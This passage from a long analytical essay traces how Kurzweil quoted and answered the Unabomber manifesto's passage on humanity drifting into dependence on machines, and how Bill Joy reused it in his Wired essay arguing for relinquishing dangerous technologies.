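The only change that could affect the argument is the loss of "and more". In the Post, people let machines make "more and more of their decisions", which describes a continuing process. The later texts have only "more of their decisions", which could describe a single step. The original wording better fits Kaczynski's claim that people lose control gradually.

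Even so, a reader of Kurzweil or Joy is unlikely to miss the point, because society still becomes "more and more complex" and machines "more and more intelligent" in the same sentence, and the next sentence begins with "Eventually". The missing "as" makes no difference, since the "As" at the start of the sentence covers both clauses. The choice between "all power" and "all the power" doesn't matter either. Joy's changes alter the rhythm and make the construction after "either" slightly uneven, but have no other effect.

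The typist accidentally skipped some text in paragraph 182. If that had happened in paragraph 173, Kurzweil might have printed an argument with a step missing, and Joy would have had no way of knowing.

### What the two notes say about publication

Kurzweil writes in note 22 that both The New York Times and The Washington Post published the manifesto in September 1995, but the Times only shared the decision and the cost. McFadden reported in *Times and The Washington Post Grant Mail Bomber's Demand* (1995) that the Times could have produced a separate section large enough for the manifesto on a Sunday, but apparently neither paper wanted it in a Sunday edition, which had a much larger circulation. Howard Kurtz, in the Post, put the cost of the published section at $30,000 to $40,000.

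Kurzweil's mistake is easy to understand. Both papers printed excerpts of about 3,000 words on 2 August 1995, and the Times later put the text on its website, on a page dated 26 May 1996. By the time Kurzweil was writing, anyone could read the manifesto under either newspaper's name.

The same mistake also circulated with digital copies. Someone who prepared The Washington Post's *The Unabomber Manifesto* (1995) for the Newton, Apple's handheld computer, introduced it as the complete text "as printed" by both papers. The introduction includes an FBI appeal to internet users, mentions a million-dollar reward, and describes the bomber as still at large, so it was probably written before Kaczynski's arrest in April 1996. Kurzweil may have picked up the error from an introduction like this. The editor of the Davis version was still repeating the error in 2019.

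Joy's "jointly" is closer to the truth, but he gives no date and doesn't mention the manifesto's real title. He cites a page number for Gelernter's memoir, but for the Kaczynski passage he refers readers only to Kurzweil and the "Unabomber Manifesto". Kurzweil gives the title in his chapter and a web address in his note.

Kaczynski numbered every paragraph of the manifesto, but Kurzweil left the numbers out of his quotation, so Joy, who copied the passage from Kurzweil, had none to reproduce. A Wired reader who wanted to see the passage in context would have had to search the manifesto's 35,000 words for it.

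## Why Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski, and how he answered him

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil opens "The New Luddite Challenge", the last section of his eighth chapter, with the machine passage and gives it no introduction. In the preceding pages he describes his companies' products, including reading machines for the blind, and looks forward to "the effective end of handicaps" within a couple of decades. The passage begins with Kaczynski's supposition that computer scientists build machines that can do everything better than people.

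Kaczynski's name appears by itself after a dash at the end of the passage. Joy used this arrangement to surprise his friends, but Kurzweil may not have meant it as a trick, because he prints his epigraphs the same way. Chapter 9 opens with short quotations from Ben Shahn and Tim Romero, each followed by a dash and a name. Kaczynski's passage is 600 words long and takes a few minutes to read, so readers have time to form an opinion of the argument before they find out whose it is. Kaczynski also writes as "we", which makes the passage easy to mistake for Kurzweil's own prose.

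Kurzweil argues in the book that computing power will keep growing exponentially, a trend he derives from what he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns. He expected computers to match the memory and speed of the human brain by around 2020, and people to merge with their machines over the rest of the century. By 2099, he forecast, there would be no clear distinction between humans and computers. Kurzweil was therefore predicting what Kaczynski had only supposed for the sake of argument.

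Kurzweil later said in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* that critics had faulted his first book for neglecting the dangers of technology, so he decided to focus on them in his 1999 book. That explains why he discussed the dangers, but not why he chose to quote Kaczynski, who had killed people, rather than someone else.

### An answer about jobs

After the quotation, Kurzweil doesn't mention Kaczynski again for ten paragraphs. He turns to the weavers of Nottingham, who made a modest but comfortable living from stockings and lace until textile machinery ruined them. He dates the machines to the early eighteenth century, presumably a slip for the nineteenth, since the weavers formed their secret society in 1812. They named "General Ned Ludd" as their leader, after a boy who, according to legend, had broken two machines through clumsiness. The weavers attacked machines at first, but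 bloody fighting followed, and the government imprisoned and hanged prominent members.

Kurzweil is sympathetic to the Luddites. He writes that new jobs designing and selling the machines were little comfort to weavers who weren't offered retraining. He also recalls that when advertising agencies began using his synthesizers instead of hiring live musicians, the musicians' union objected. His company replied that the technology was good for musicians, since makers of low-budget industrial films could now afford original music. The argument didn't go over well, because the people who played synthesizers tended not to belong to the union.

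He then argues that automation has created more and better jobs than it has destroyed, and supports this with American figures.

| | 1870 | 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 12 million | 126 million |
| Share of the civilian population with jobs | about one third | about two thirds |
| Output per person, in 1958 dollars | $530 | at least ten times as much |
| Adults with a high-school diploma | 2 percent | over 80 percent |
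| College students | 52,000 | 15 million |

The shares in the second row use different populations. The United States had about 270 million people in 1998, so 126 million jobs was fewer than one for every two people. Two thirds is roughly right for working-age adults, while one third in 1870 is a share of everybody, including children. Population growth also accounted for much of the increase in jobs. Still, the share of people with jobs did rise, and Kurzweil is clearly right that a century of automation had not produced mass unemployment.

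But he doesn't rely on this record to predict the future. He argues that automation removes jobs from the bottom of a "skill ladder" and adds new ones at the top, which is why societies spend more and more on education. He asks what will happen when the ladder rises beyond the abilities of most people, and finally of any person. Education can't solve that problem, so he concludes that humans can keep pace only by merging with the technology they have created.

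Kurzweil therefore concedes that his statistics don't apply to the machine passage, where machines already do everything better than people. The statistics would be a better reply to paragraph 175 of the manifesto, which he doesn't quote. There Kaczynski supposes that artificial intelligence fails and the remaining jobs demand ever more training. Kurzweil's skill ladder describes much the same trend, but he sees the extra training as an improvement, while Kaczynski sees it as a form of submission.

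### Merging with the machines

In the drift into dependence that Kaczynski describes, people lose control because they hand over decisions to machines, and this could happen even if everyone had a job. Kurzweil never says in this section that people will keep the important decisions for themselves, or that they could take them back.

Kurzweil's proposal that people merge with machines could still serve as a reply, although he doesn't present it as one. Kaczynski's argument depends on decisions becoming too complex for people to make intelligently. If people's abilities grew as fast as the machines', that might never happen. After a merger, there would also be no separate machines for people to be at the mercy of.

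One difficulty with Kurzweil's answer is that machines might outdo people for years before people can merge with them. He forecast that a $1,000 computer would have roughly the computing capacity of a human brain in 2019 and of a thousand brains in 2029, when implants to improve memory and reasoning would only be "becoming available." Computing capacity is not the same as intelligence, and he expected the software to take longer than the hardware, but his timetable still leaves room for such a period. People could hand over a great many decisions in that time.

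Another difficulty is that merging is a form of dependence, since people who had merged could turn the machines off only by turning off part of their own minds. In Kurzweil's account, people would also find it hard to decline the merger. He expects that by 2099, humans without implants will be unable to take part meaningfully in conversations with those who have them. He calls merging the "only way" to keep pace, which is close to Kaczynski's claim that people will have "no practical choice".

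Both men also expect people to be altered to suit a world run by advanced technology. Kaczynski dreads this. In paragraph 174, kind rulers have to engineer their subjects because life has become purposeless. Kurzweil opens his book with a similar problem, recalling an episode of *The Twilight Zone* in which a dead gambler wins every game, grows desperate with boredom, asks to leave heaven for "the other place", and learns that he is already there. His complaint is the same as that of the manifesto's man who can have anything by wishing for it. Kurzweil then asks whether people have the psychological capacity for all the good things to come. He answers "Probably not", and adds that this "might change as well".

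Kurzweil doesn't say in the prologue who would make that change or whether people could refuse it, and those are the points that make paragraph 174 frightening. In "The New Luddite Challenge", he doesn't answer the paragraph's claim that a tiny elite will control the machines. His only answer to its claim that the masses will be superfluous is to suggest that they merge with the machines.

### The verdict on Kaczynski

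Kurzweil eventually returns to Kaczynski and answers him in one paragraph. He writes that Kaczynski makes "a compelling case for the dangers and damages" of industrialization, but that his vision of a return to nature is "neither compelling nor feasible" because there is too little nature left and there are too many people. Kurzweil concludes that "for better or worse, we're stuck with technology."

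This is a strong objection to Kaczynski's remedy, and Kaczynski had largely granted its factual basis by admitting that a sudden breakdown would kill many people. But the problem he described could be real even if his remedy would be worse. Anyone who says that people are stuck with technology also agrees that they can't turn it off, which is where the drift described in paragraph 173 ends.

Kurzweil also makes Kaczynski's remedy sound gentler than it was. He describes it as a "simple return to nature", in which humanity gives up its technology. He leaves out the revolution, and the deaths that Kaczynski was prepared to accept.

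### Molly's questions

Kurzweil ends many of his chapters with a conversation between himself and an invented reader, whom he eventually calls Molly. A Publishers Weekly reviewer found this "awkward", but in chapter 8 the conversation discusses Kaczynski better than the main text does. Kurzweil wrote both sides of the conversation, so Molly's objections show which criticisms he expected.

After some talk about computer-generated poems and paintings, Molly brings up the Kaczynski quotation. Kurzweil began the chapter by observing that few people would have noticed if every computer had stopped in 1960, whereas in 1999 it would be "another matter". She asks whether this means people are already as dependent on machines as Kaczynski feared. Kurzweil replies that they are "certainly there" in terms of dependence, but not yet in terms of machine intelligence.

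This is Kurzweil's only direct reply to the drift argument in the chapter. He accepts half of it and answers the other half only with "not yet." But he was predicting computers with the capacity of a human brain within about twenty years, and machines with human-level ability not long after, so by his own forecast that answer would soon stop being true. He could still have argued that intelligent machines would leave people in control, but Molly doesn't press him and the conversation moves on.

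Molly asks instead why Kurzweil chose to quote Kaczynski. Kurzweil first says that the manifesto is as persuasive as any other account of the alienation, social dislocation and environmental damage that technology causes. Molly replies that this misses her point, which is that the Luddites would hardly want a murderer as their symbol, and that Kurzweil is discrediting them by making Kaczynski their spokesman.

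Kurzweil calls the objection legitimate. He answers that Kaczynski is an example of violent Luddism, which he thinks may well return because machines pose a fundamental challenge to the human race. But the machine passage illustrates that threat poorly, since it contains no call to violence. The chapter on strategy would have been a better choice. Molly is also unconvinced, and tells him that he seemed to be using the quotation as more than an example of a fringe phenomenon. He then admits that he "was surprised how much of Kaczynski's manifesto" he agreed with.

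That is probably the real reason, since it fits how he presented the passage. He gave it more than a page, under his own heading, and let readers take in the argument before they could object to its author. Molly's complaint is still fair, because other critics of technology had made similar arguments without killing anyone, and Kaczynski had taken many of his ideas from them. Kurzweil could have quoted Jacques Ellul on the autonomy of technology, though he would have had trouble finding such a compact story about intelligent machines.

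Molly later returns to the murders. Kurzweil says he is glad Kaczynski is in prison and that his tactics deserve punishment, but that terrorism survives because it is effective. Molly disagrees, arguing that people dismiss a terrorist's ideas along with his crimes. Kurzweil answers with the "society of mind", the theory that a mind consists of many competing parts. One part decides that the ideas must be as crazy as the acts, while another supposes that somebody who goes to such extremes must feel strongly, and that a more moderate version of his views might be legitimate.

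Kurzweil may be right about the psychology, but the inference he describes is a bad one, because neither the strength of Kaczynski's feelings nor his crimes are evidence of whether machines will take control. Molly compares the effect to Hitler's "big lie". Kurzweil sees a similarity, but says that both Hitler's views and his tactics were extreme, while many aspects of Kaczynski's argument are reasonable.

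### The good parts and the bad parts

Kurzweil quotes a second extract from the manifesto, most of paragraph 121, to show Molly what he agrees with. Kaczynski argues that modern technology is a unified system whose parts depend on one another, so nobody can keep the good parts and get rid of the bad. His example is medical progress, which relies on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science. Advanced treatments also need expensive equipment that only a rich, technologically progressive society can supply, so anyone who wants the treatments has to accept the whole system.

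"So far, so good", Kurzweil comments. He disagrees with Kaczynski's next step, the judgment that the bad parts outweigh the good, though he doesn't think it is crazy. He concedes that humanity may come to regret its technological path, but says he believes the potential gains are worth the risk. He adds that this is a belief and "not a position I can easily demonstrate".

The admission is unusually frank for a book of confident forecasts. It means that Kurzweil had no argument that could settle the main disagreement. He thought he could calculate how fast computers would improve, but his view that people should welcome the result depended on how he weighed the gains against the dangers.

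Both men may have accepted paragraph 121 too readily. The example of medicine shows that advanced hospitals need a good deal of other technology, but not that they need all of it. A country can have antibiotics without nerve gas, although the same chemistry underlies both. Kaczynski could answer that the knowledge remains and someone will eventually use it, but that is an argument about how hard a ban is to enforce, which varies a lot from case to case.

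If the parts of technology are inseparable, people can only accept all of it, as Kurzweil does, or reject all of it, as Kaczynski does. Joy's selective relinquishment would then be impossible.

Kurzweil doesn't keep to the all-or-nothing view. By the end of the conversation, he tells Molly that people shouldn't regard the advance of technology as an impersonal, inexorable force. When she reminds him that he has called it inexorable throughout the book, he answers that nobody is going to stop it, but that people can shape it and "channel its direction", as he has tried to do in his own work. His answer is consistent if shaping technology means choosing what to build next. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that the bad parts always come with the good ones, and Kurzweil gives no example of a dangerous technology that people should steer away from.

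Molly also asks what gains could justify the risk. Kurzweil mentions prosperity, health and longer lives, but says these are not his main point. He sees expanding the mind and creating knowledge as "an essential spiritual quest". When Molly asks whether people are to risk humanity's survival for this quest, he replies, "Yeah, basically".

He then adds that the material gains, not the spiritual ones, are "seducing society down this path". Kaczynski would have agreed, since people in his story never decide to take the great risk either. Kurzweil had his own reason for wanting to go down the path, but by his account most people were on it for a different one.

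### James Q. Wilson's praise

When Molly remarks on how coherent the quotation is, Kurzweil cites the political scientist James Q. Wilson. In Kurzweil's version, Wilson wrote that the manifesto's language is "clear, precise and calm" and that its argument is subtle, with nothing like "the wild claims or irrational speculation that a lunatic might produce". The book has notes for the history of the Luddites and for the manifesto, but none for the Wilson quotation.

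The remark is genuine. It comes from a January 1998 article by Wilson, which the Deseret News reprinted as *Kaczynski's Actions Prove He Is Not Insane*. The reprint has almost the same two sentences that Kurzweil quotes, but the second ends at "irrational speculation" and doesn't mention a lunatic. Kurzweil probably didn't invent the extra words, because the newspaper seems to have shortened the article. In the reprint, Wilson says that if the manifesto is a madman's work, the writings of many political philosophers are "scarcely more sane". Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested* quotes the same sentence with the names Rousseau, Paine and Marx included. An editor who removed those names could also have removed the words about a lunatic. The original article in The New York Times would show whether Wilson wrote them.

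Kurzweil left out the context of Wilson's words, which matters more than how he ended the sentence. Wilson was writing about whether Kaczynski was fit to stand trial and legally responsible for his actions. Under the federal rule Wilson describes, defendants are insane if they did not understand the nature of their acts or did not know the acts were wrong. Wilson cited the manifesto, along with Kaczynski's skill at making bombs and avoiding detection, as evidence that he was sane and could be held to account.

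Wilson also made his praise conditional, calling Kaczynski's manifesto carefully reasoned "once you grant his first assumption", which was that the Industrial Revolution had been a tragedy for human life. Wilson didn't endorse that assumption, and he acknowledged that some people would find it absurd, even irrational. He compared the manifesto to the work of a very good graduate student.

Wilson said he had studied the manifesto carefully because it mentioned him. Kaczynski described him as an eminent social scientist who wanted to socialize people more effectively, a reference Wilson found neither openly hostile nor wildly inaccurate.

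Kurzweil uses the remark fairly when he tells Molly that the manifesto is not what one would expect from a madman, since Wilson thought so too. But the remark also helps to justify quoting Kaczynski at length, and Wilson's article doesn't support that. A prosecutor could have used Wilson's words without any interest in intelligent machines. Smithsonian Magazine makes a similar shift when it quotes Wilson to show that some people took the manifesto's ideas seriously.

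Other academics did read the manifesto for its ideas. The political theorist Michael Weinstein "studiously ignored" it when The Washington Post first published it, but later looked at it because a student kept urging him to. He read it carefully only after a colleague got a copy from "cyberspace" and pressed it on him.

### The reviewers

David Nartonis mentioned the manifesto in print before Joy did, in *Mapping the pace of artificial intelligence*, published in The Christian Science Monitor on 11 March 1999. He reported that Kurzweil considered total resistance to technology futile, gave the manifesto as an example, and quoted Kurzweil's verdict that Kaczynski's vision was neither compelling nor feasible. Nartonis did not quote Kaczynski, mention the drift into dependence on machines, or say that Kurzweil had reprinted three paragraphs of the manifesto.

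Other reviewers were more interested in whether machines could be conscious. John Searle, who had argued with Kurzweil in the hotel bar, wrote a long and hostile review for The New York Review of Books of 8 April 1999 that didn't mention Kaczynski. He was willing to assume that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted, but he objected that they would only be manipulating symbols, as Deep Blue did when it beat Garry Kasparov at chess, and that no amount of computing power would make them conscious.

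If Searle is right, Kurzweil's hope of living on as software is seriously weakened, because the software might not be conscious. Kaczynski's drift argument is unaffected, because people in it hand decisions to machines for their "better results", whether or not the machines are conscious. Searle uses the same two words when he allows that a chess computer is, in a metaphorical sense, more intelligent than a person. A reader could accept his whole review and still worry about paragraph 173.

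Sawyer and Dewdney's *On Ray Kurzweil's The Age Of Spiritual Machines* (1999) came closer to Kaczynski's concerns without naming him. Robert Sawyer, a science-fiction writer, admired Kurzweil's book but found it too optimistic. He compared humans to Neanderthals and intelligent machines to Cro-Magnons, and expected a conflict that humans would lose. Kaczynski, however, argued that people could lose control without any conflict.

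A. K. Dewdney, a computer scientist who thought Kurzweil's book a fantasy, imagined himself uploaded into a computer in 2020 with every wish granted. "Where's the challenge?" he asked. He expected nothing spiritual from such beings, and thought people grow through self-denial and serving others. Kaczynski's complaint about effortless satisfaction is much the same, though he would have put it in terms of the power process.

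John McLaughlin, a professor of English, quoted from the conversation about Kaczynski in a review headed *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He was looking for what Kurzweil meant by "spiritual" and found very little. He quoted the lines about risking the human race for a spiritual quest, but left out that Kurzweil and Molly were discussing the Unabomber.

The four reviews suggest that a reader in 1999 could easily treat the machine passage as a minor part of a book about computers and consciousness, though they are too few to prove that nobody else noticed it. After Joy's essay, the passage was much harder to overlook. Slashdot's *A.I. and the Future*, posted on the technology news site in July 2001, opens with Kaczynski's prediction that humanity will drift into dependence on machines, then turns to Steven Spielberg and, third, to Kurzweil.

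## What Joy did with the passage

Joy printed the whole machine passage near the start of his essay without first naming its author. He introduced it only as a dystopian scenario from Kurzweil's book and the part that had troubled him most. Immediately after the passage, he named Kaczynski and explained that readers of the book don't learn who wrote the passage until they turn the page. Wired's readers got nearly the same surprise as Kurzweil's, though Joy had already told them to expect something bad.

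Joy then wrote that he was "no apologist for Kaczynski", gave the number of dead, and said that one of the bombs had gravely injured his friend David Gelernter. After this, he granted "some merit" to the reasoning in "this single passage". He said this was difficult to admit, but he did so because calling Kaczynski a Luddite "does not dismiss his argument". His concession covered only the passage's three paragraphs, and he gave no sign of having read the rest of the manifesto.

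In a note at the end of the essay, Joy quotes Gelernter's memoir on the newspapers' decision to publish and says he agrees with him. Gelernter thought it was a tough call. He wrote that he "would have told them not to publish" but was glad they hadn't asked him. Joy's agreement is odd because the note accompanies 600 words he quotes from the same manifesto, although by 2000 nobody was threatening to kill people over its publication and anyone could read it on the web.

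### The test on friends

Before he wrote the essay, Joy showed friends the passage in Kurzweil's book and watched them discover who had written it. He doesn't say how many friends he showed it to, what they thought of the argument, or whether any changed their minds.

A blind reading of this kind can show whether people judge an argument differently once they know who made it. If a friend agrees with the paragraph on dependence and objects only after turning the page and learning that Kaczynski wrote it, the objection is probably to him rather than to the argument. That would support Joy's point that Kaczynski's crimes don't refute him, but it would not show that Kaczynski was right. Clever people can find a bad argument persuasive, and Joy's friends probably had a lot in common with one another.

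They also weren't really reading blind, since the book they were holding had Kurzweil's name on the cover and most of them must have taken him for the author. When they turned the page, they learned that the passage was by a murderer and not by a respected inventor, and Joy couldn't tell whether they reacted more to losing Kurzweil as the author or to finding out it was Kaczynski. He could have run a better test by telling one group of readers that Kurzweil wrote the passage, telling another that Kaczynski did, and telling a third nothing, then asking them all what they thought of the argument before anyone learned the truth.

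The surprise also depended on where the quotation stops. Five paragraphs later in the manifesto, Kaczynski wants to "dump the whole stinking system", which few people would have mistaken for Kurzweil's writing. Knowing who wrote the passage might prompt readers to ask what the argument was for, though it doesn't help them judge whether people will hand their decisions to machines.

### What Joy left out

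Joy never mentions that Kurzweil answered Kaczynski. He tells readers that Kurzweil's book outlines a utopia and contains this dystopian passage, but he doesn't explain why the passage is there. Readers could easily suppose that Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski with approval.

Kurzweil's arguments in reply were not much of a loss. Most were about jobs or the impossibility of returning to nature, and they barely addressed the drift into dependence. The conversation with Molly was a bigger omission, because her complaint that quoting a murderer discredits other critics of technology also applies to Joy. Joy could have replied that he had met the argument in this passage and that it would have been dishonest to pretend he had a more respectable source. That is a decent answer, and he comes close to giving it when he says he felt "compelled to confront" the passage.

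Joy also left out everything around the passage in the manifesto, including the scenario in which artificial intelligence fails and the call for a revolution against industrial society. He hadn't read those parts, but Kurzweil had told his readers that Kaczynski wanted people to give up technology and return to nature, and Joy left that out too. The essay presents Kaczynski's diagnosis and mentions the murders, but doesn't say what Kaczynski proposed.

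The gap matters because Joy goes on to make his own proposal to give up certain technologies. A reader who knew that Kaczynski wanted to give up nearly all technology would have asked how the two proposals differed. Joy provides material for an answer much later, in an account of his career, where he writes that the Industrial Revolution "has immeasurably improved everyone's life". The manifesto's first sentence calls the same revolution and its consequences "a disaster for the human race". Joy may not have known he was contradicting it, but pointing out the contrast would have helped him.

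### Kurzweil's heading

Joy kept Kurzweil's heading, "The New Luddite Challenge", which appears in capitals directly above the passage in his essay. In Kurzweil's book, the heading covers a whole section, including Kurzweil's reply. Kaczynski's heading was "The Future", and he doesn't mention Luddites in the three paragraphs.

Joy doesn't say whose heading it is. Its position makes it look like the title of the passage, as if Kaczynski had presented himself as a new Luddite issuing a challenge. Joy probably didn't intend to suggest this, since he also copied a heading with his extract from Moravec. But by the time he calls Kaczynski "clearly a Luddite" a few lines later, readers have already seen the word in capitals.

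At least one reader, Kevin Kilty (2000), made a larger mistake. His *Bill Joy's Fears*, a sarcastic critique on his own website, says that Joy "refers to his concerns as 'New Luddite' thinking" and considers the manifesto a good expression of them. But Joy had written, "I trust it is clear that I am not a Luddite." Kilty took Kurzweil's heading for a section about Kaczynski to be Joy's name for his own views.

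Kilty then answered the passage one premise at a time, treating the premises as Joy's. He also combined Kaczynski's two alternatives into one argument. He listed the drift into dependence, control by an elite and the elite's greater power over the masses, then considered what would follow from "the three preceding premises being true". Kaczynski offered dependence and elite control as alternatives, so his argument doesn't require all three premises to be true at once.

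Some of his replies are better than his reading. He answers the claim about an elite by saying that politicians will want to be part of it and that they get their power from voters, a possibility Kaczynski ignored. He is less convincing on dependence. He thinks it is too late to worry, because the Earth couldn't support its population without technology and people have relied on crops and animals for thousands of years without minding, but crops and animals don't make decisions for people. He dismisses the claim that the masses will be superfluous by saying that the economy of 2000 was short of workers, although Kaczynski was supposing machines that could do all the work.

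### Unintended consequences

After printing the passage and naming its author, Joy interprets it as a description of unintended consequences, which he connects with Murphy's law, that anything that can go wrong will. His examples are antibiotics, which have led to resistant bacteria, and DDT, which was meant to eliminate malarial mosquitoes but produced mosquitoes that could survive it. He attributes such surprises to the complexity of the systems involved, where many parts affect one another and a change to one spreads in ways that are hard to predict.

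This only partly fits the passage. In Kaczynski's story of dependence, nothing goes wrong in the sense of Murphy's law. People let machines decide because the machines make better decisions, and the machines continue to do so. Nobody intends the dependence that results from all these reasonable choices. Antibiotics are a fair comparison to that extent, since each prescription may help a patient while all of them together breed resistance. DDT is a worse comparison, because the spraying stopped doing what people wanted.

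The other half of the passage describes an elite that might exterminate the masses, lower their birth rate with propaganda, or treat their discontent as an illness. These acts would be deliberate, so they don't fit Joy's reading of the passage as a warning about unintended consequences. By reading it that way, he had set aside the paragraph on the elite before his own argument began.

### Dinner with Danny Hillis

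After showing his passages to friends, Joy took them to Danny Hillis, a computer designer who had cofounded the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines. Joy respected Hillis's knowledge of the information and physical sciences more than anyone else's. He flew to Los Angeles just to have dinner with Hillis and his wife, Pati, and went through what he calls his "now-familiar routine" with the passages. In response to Kurzweil's prediction that people would merge with robots, Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

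Joy was surprised, then decided he shouldn't have been, because he had seen Hillis's remark in Kurzweil's book that he would accept a body of silicon if it let him live to 200. The remark is the epigraph to the eleventh chapter of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil's text reads "as fond of my body as anyone else", and Joy omits "else", an error about as serious as those in his copy of the machine passage.

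Hillis meant to be reassuring, but his answer is close to a summary of the danger in paragraph 173, that people could drift into dependence on machines because the changes are gradual and they get used to each one. Hillis wasn't talking about Kaczynski, and getting used to something isn't always a mistake. Still, Joy doesn't remark on the resemblance, though he had just shown Hillis the passage. He records only that Hillis seemed at peace with the process and its risks and that he himself was not.

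The chapter that opens with Hillis's remark, set in 2029, contains material even more useful to Joy. Kurzweil forecasts that human beings will realize that freeing their civilization from its dependence on machine intelligence "is not possible". Molly, now about fifty, explains that artificial magistrates in the courts are officially the agents of a human judge but make most of the decisions. "There's really no choice", she says, because the issues are too complicated and the process would otherwise take too long.

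These are the steps of Kaczynski's argument in the same order: complexity, delegation, and then a dependence that nobody can undo. Kurzweil presents them as part of a future he mostly welcomes. Joy could have used the chapter to show that an optimist also predicted the drift into dependence. Perhaps he saw only its first page, or was more interested in another danger by the time he wrote.

### Self-replication and small groups

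Joy introduces that other danger through a novel. He writes that while thinking about Kurzweil, Kaczynski and Moravec, he remembered Frank Herbert's *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and releases a disease that kills selectively. Joy adds in brackets, "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist."

Until this aside, Kaczynski has been the author of an argument that Joy feels obliged to take seriously, but here he becomes an example of the kind of person Joy fears. His opinions about machines no longer matter. The important facts about him are now that he was clever, worked alone and wanted to kill people, and that he had only homemade bombs to do it with.

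Joy then turns to self-replication. Robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines share what he calls an amplifying factor, because they may be able to copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, but "one bot can become many". The nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century needed rare materials, protected information or large installations. He argues that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need only knowledge, so individuals and small groups could misuse them. He coins the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for such misuse. He also fears accidents, above all the "gray goo" that Eric Drexler, the best-known theorist of nanotechnology, had described. In that scenario, tiny self-copying machines escape and consume the living world.

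The dangers in the passage and the danger in the rest of the essay have little in common.

| | Drift into dependence | Rule by an elite | Self-replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings it about | Nearly everyone | A few rulers | One person, a small group or a careless laboratory |
| What they want | Better decisions | Control, or the good of the masses | To do harm, or nothing of the kind |
| What the technology must be able to do | Decide better than people | Do all the work | Copy itself |
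| How it happens | Gradually | As the rulers choose | Perhaps suddenly |
| Where power ends up | With the machines | With the elite | With anyone who has the knowledge |

The last row shows how far Joy had moved from Kaczynski's view. Kaczynski expected technology to concentrate power in a few people, while Joy feared it would give almost anybody the power to destroy. Both could happen, but measures against one may make the other worse. For example, stopping individuals from building dangerous things requires someone to watch them, which may give the watchers more power.

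Kurzweil had already described some of these dangers in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He forecast that by 2019 the main threat to security would come from small groups, and that anyone with the knowledge and equipment of a typical graduate student could create a devastating disease. Molly tells him about a 2013 attack in Oklahoma, where a former student released a modified flu virus that killed sixteen thousand people. She also mentions a second manifesto by Kaczynski, written in pencil in his Colorado prison and smuggled out by a guard. She says it was particularly effective on the danger of disease-causing machines built by nanotechnology.

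Kurzweil had imagined Kaczynski giving a warning much like the one Joy gave in Wired a year later. Joy doesn't mention any of this. He says Kurzweil must be understating the dangers. That may have been a fair judgment of the partial preprint he first read, but it is harder to defend as a judgment of the finished book.

### How much of the passage remained

Traces of the drift into dependence appear later in Joy's essay, most clearly where he writes that with each of the new technologies, "a sequence of small, individually sensible advances" adds up to great power and great danger. Kaczynski makes the same point about cars and telephones in a part of the manifesto that Kurzweil didn't reprint, so Joy either reached it independently or inferred it from the machine passage. Near the end, Joy quotes Thoreau's complaint that people don't ride on the railroad but "it rides upon us", and he writes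 that the world is entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes".

Joy's long account of the atomic bomb is also about people reaching an outcome they never quite decided on. The physicists at Los Alamos began work for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first, and they carried on after Germany's defeat. Joy puts this down mainly to momentum. He quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said that the bomb fell on Japan because "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no". But the physicists didn't depend on the bomb and could have stopped work at any time, whereas the people in Kaczynski's passage would die if they turned off their machines.

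Joy worries that robots will replace the human species and that someone will release a plague, but he never returns to the passage's question of what happens when machines that nobody wants to misuse make better decisions than people do. A ban on self-replicating robots would not address that problem, because a country could obey the ban fully and still hand its power grid, hospitals and budget to computers that never copied themselves.

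Joy's own work bore on the passage more directly than he seems to have noticed. He was trying to make software more reliable, and he writes that he has always believed this makes the world safer. If he came to believe the opposite, he says, he would be morally obliged to stop. In the machine passage, people hand over their decisions because machines get better results. Unreliable software gives them a good reason to keep a human in charge, and that reason weakens as software becomes more reliable.

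Joy makes even less use of the passage's scenario of rule by an elite. He comes closest when he warns that genetic engineering could divide humanity into "several separate and unequal species" and so threaten the equality on which democracy rests. He spends one sentence on this, then says his main concern with genetic engineering is narrower, that it gives people the power to create a White Plague.

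The rest of the essay can be followed without the passage, as a summary by the journalist Douglas Dixon (2000) shows. Dixon summarized the essay in detail in *Manifest Technology*, a column for a Princeton newspaper, before a lecture Joy was to give at the Institute for Advanced Study. He covered Kurzweil, the speed of computers, self-replication, small groups, gray goo and relinquishment. He mentioned neither Kaczynski nor dependence on machines, yet the summary seems complete. The passage gave Joy a reason to worry and encouraged his readers to keep reading, but he didn't base his conclusions on it.

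### Relinquishment

Joy leads up to his proposal with estimates of humanity's odds of survival. He reports that the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and that Kurzweil thought humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through". Kurzweil presumably meant this to be hopeful, but Joy quotes it because a chance only just better than even leaves nearly the same chance of disaster. He gives a page reference for Leslie but no source for Kurzweil. The phrase isn't in the chapters of Kurzweil's book on 2019 and 2029, where Molly talks about plagues and runaway machines, so Joy may have found it elsewhere in the book or heard it from Kurzweil.

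He then considers how people might protect themselves. They could leave the Earth, but most would have to stay behind, and the dangers might follow those who left. They could build shields, such as the immune system of tiny machines that Drexler had suggested for the biosphere, but such a shield might attack the biosphere itself. Joy concludes that the only realistic course is relinquishment, including limits on the pursuit of "certain kinds of knowledge".

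In paragraph 121 of the manifesto, Kaczynski claims that the bad parts of technology always come with the good ones, which would make Joy's proposal unworkable. Joy doesn't mention the paragraph, although it was the most direct objection to his proposal in either of the texts he drew on.

Joy concedes something similar in his own words. He writes that nuclear technology's military and commercial uses were reasonably easy to separate, while those of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics "do not divide clearly". Companies around the world were developing these technologies for profit. Checking that nobody was doing forbidden work would therefore require inspections on an unprecedented scale, both online and in laboratories, and he expects strong resistance to the loss of privacy and trade secrets. He also wants scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations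 even if they would suffer greatly for it.

Joy cites biological and chemical weapons as evidence that dangerous technologies can be given up. The United States unilaterally stopped developing biological weapons. Joy says the government saw that they would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them, so the country would be safer if nobody developed them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 extended the ban to other countries.

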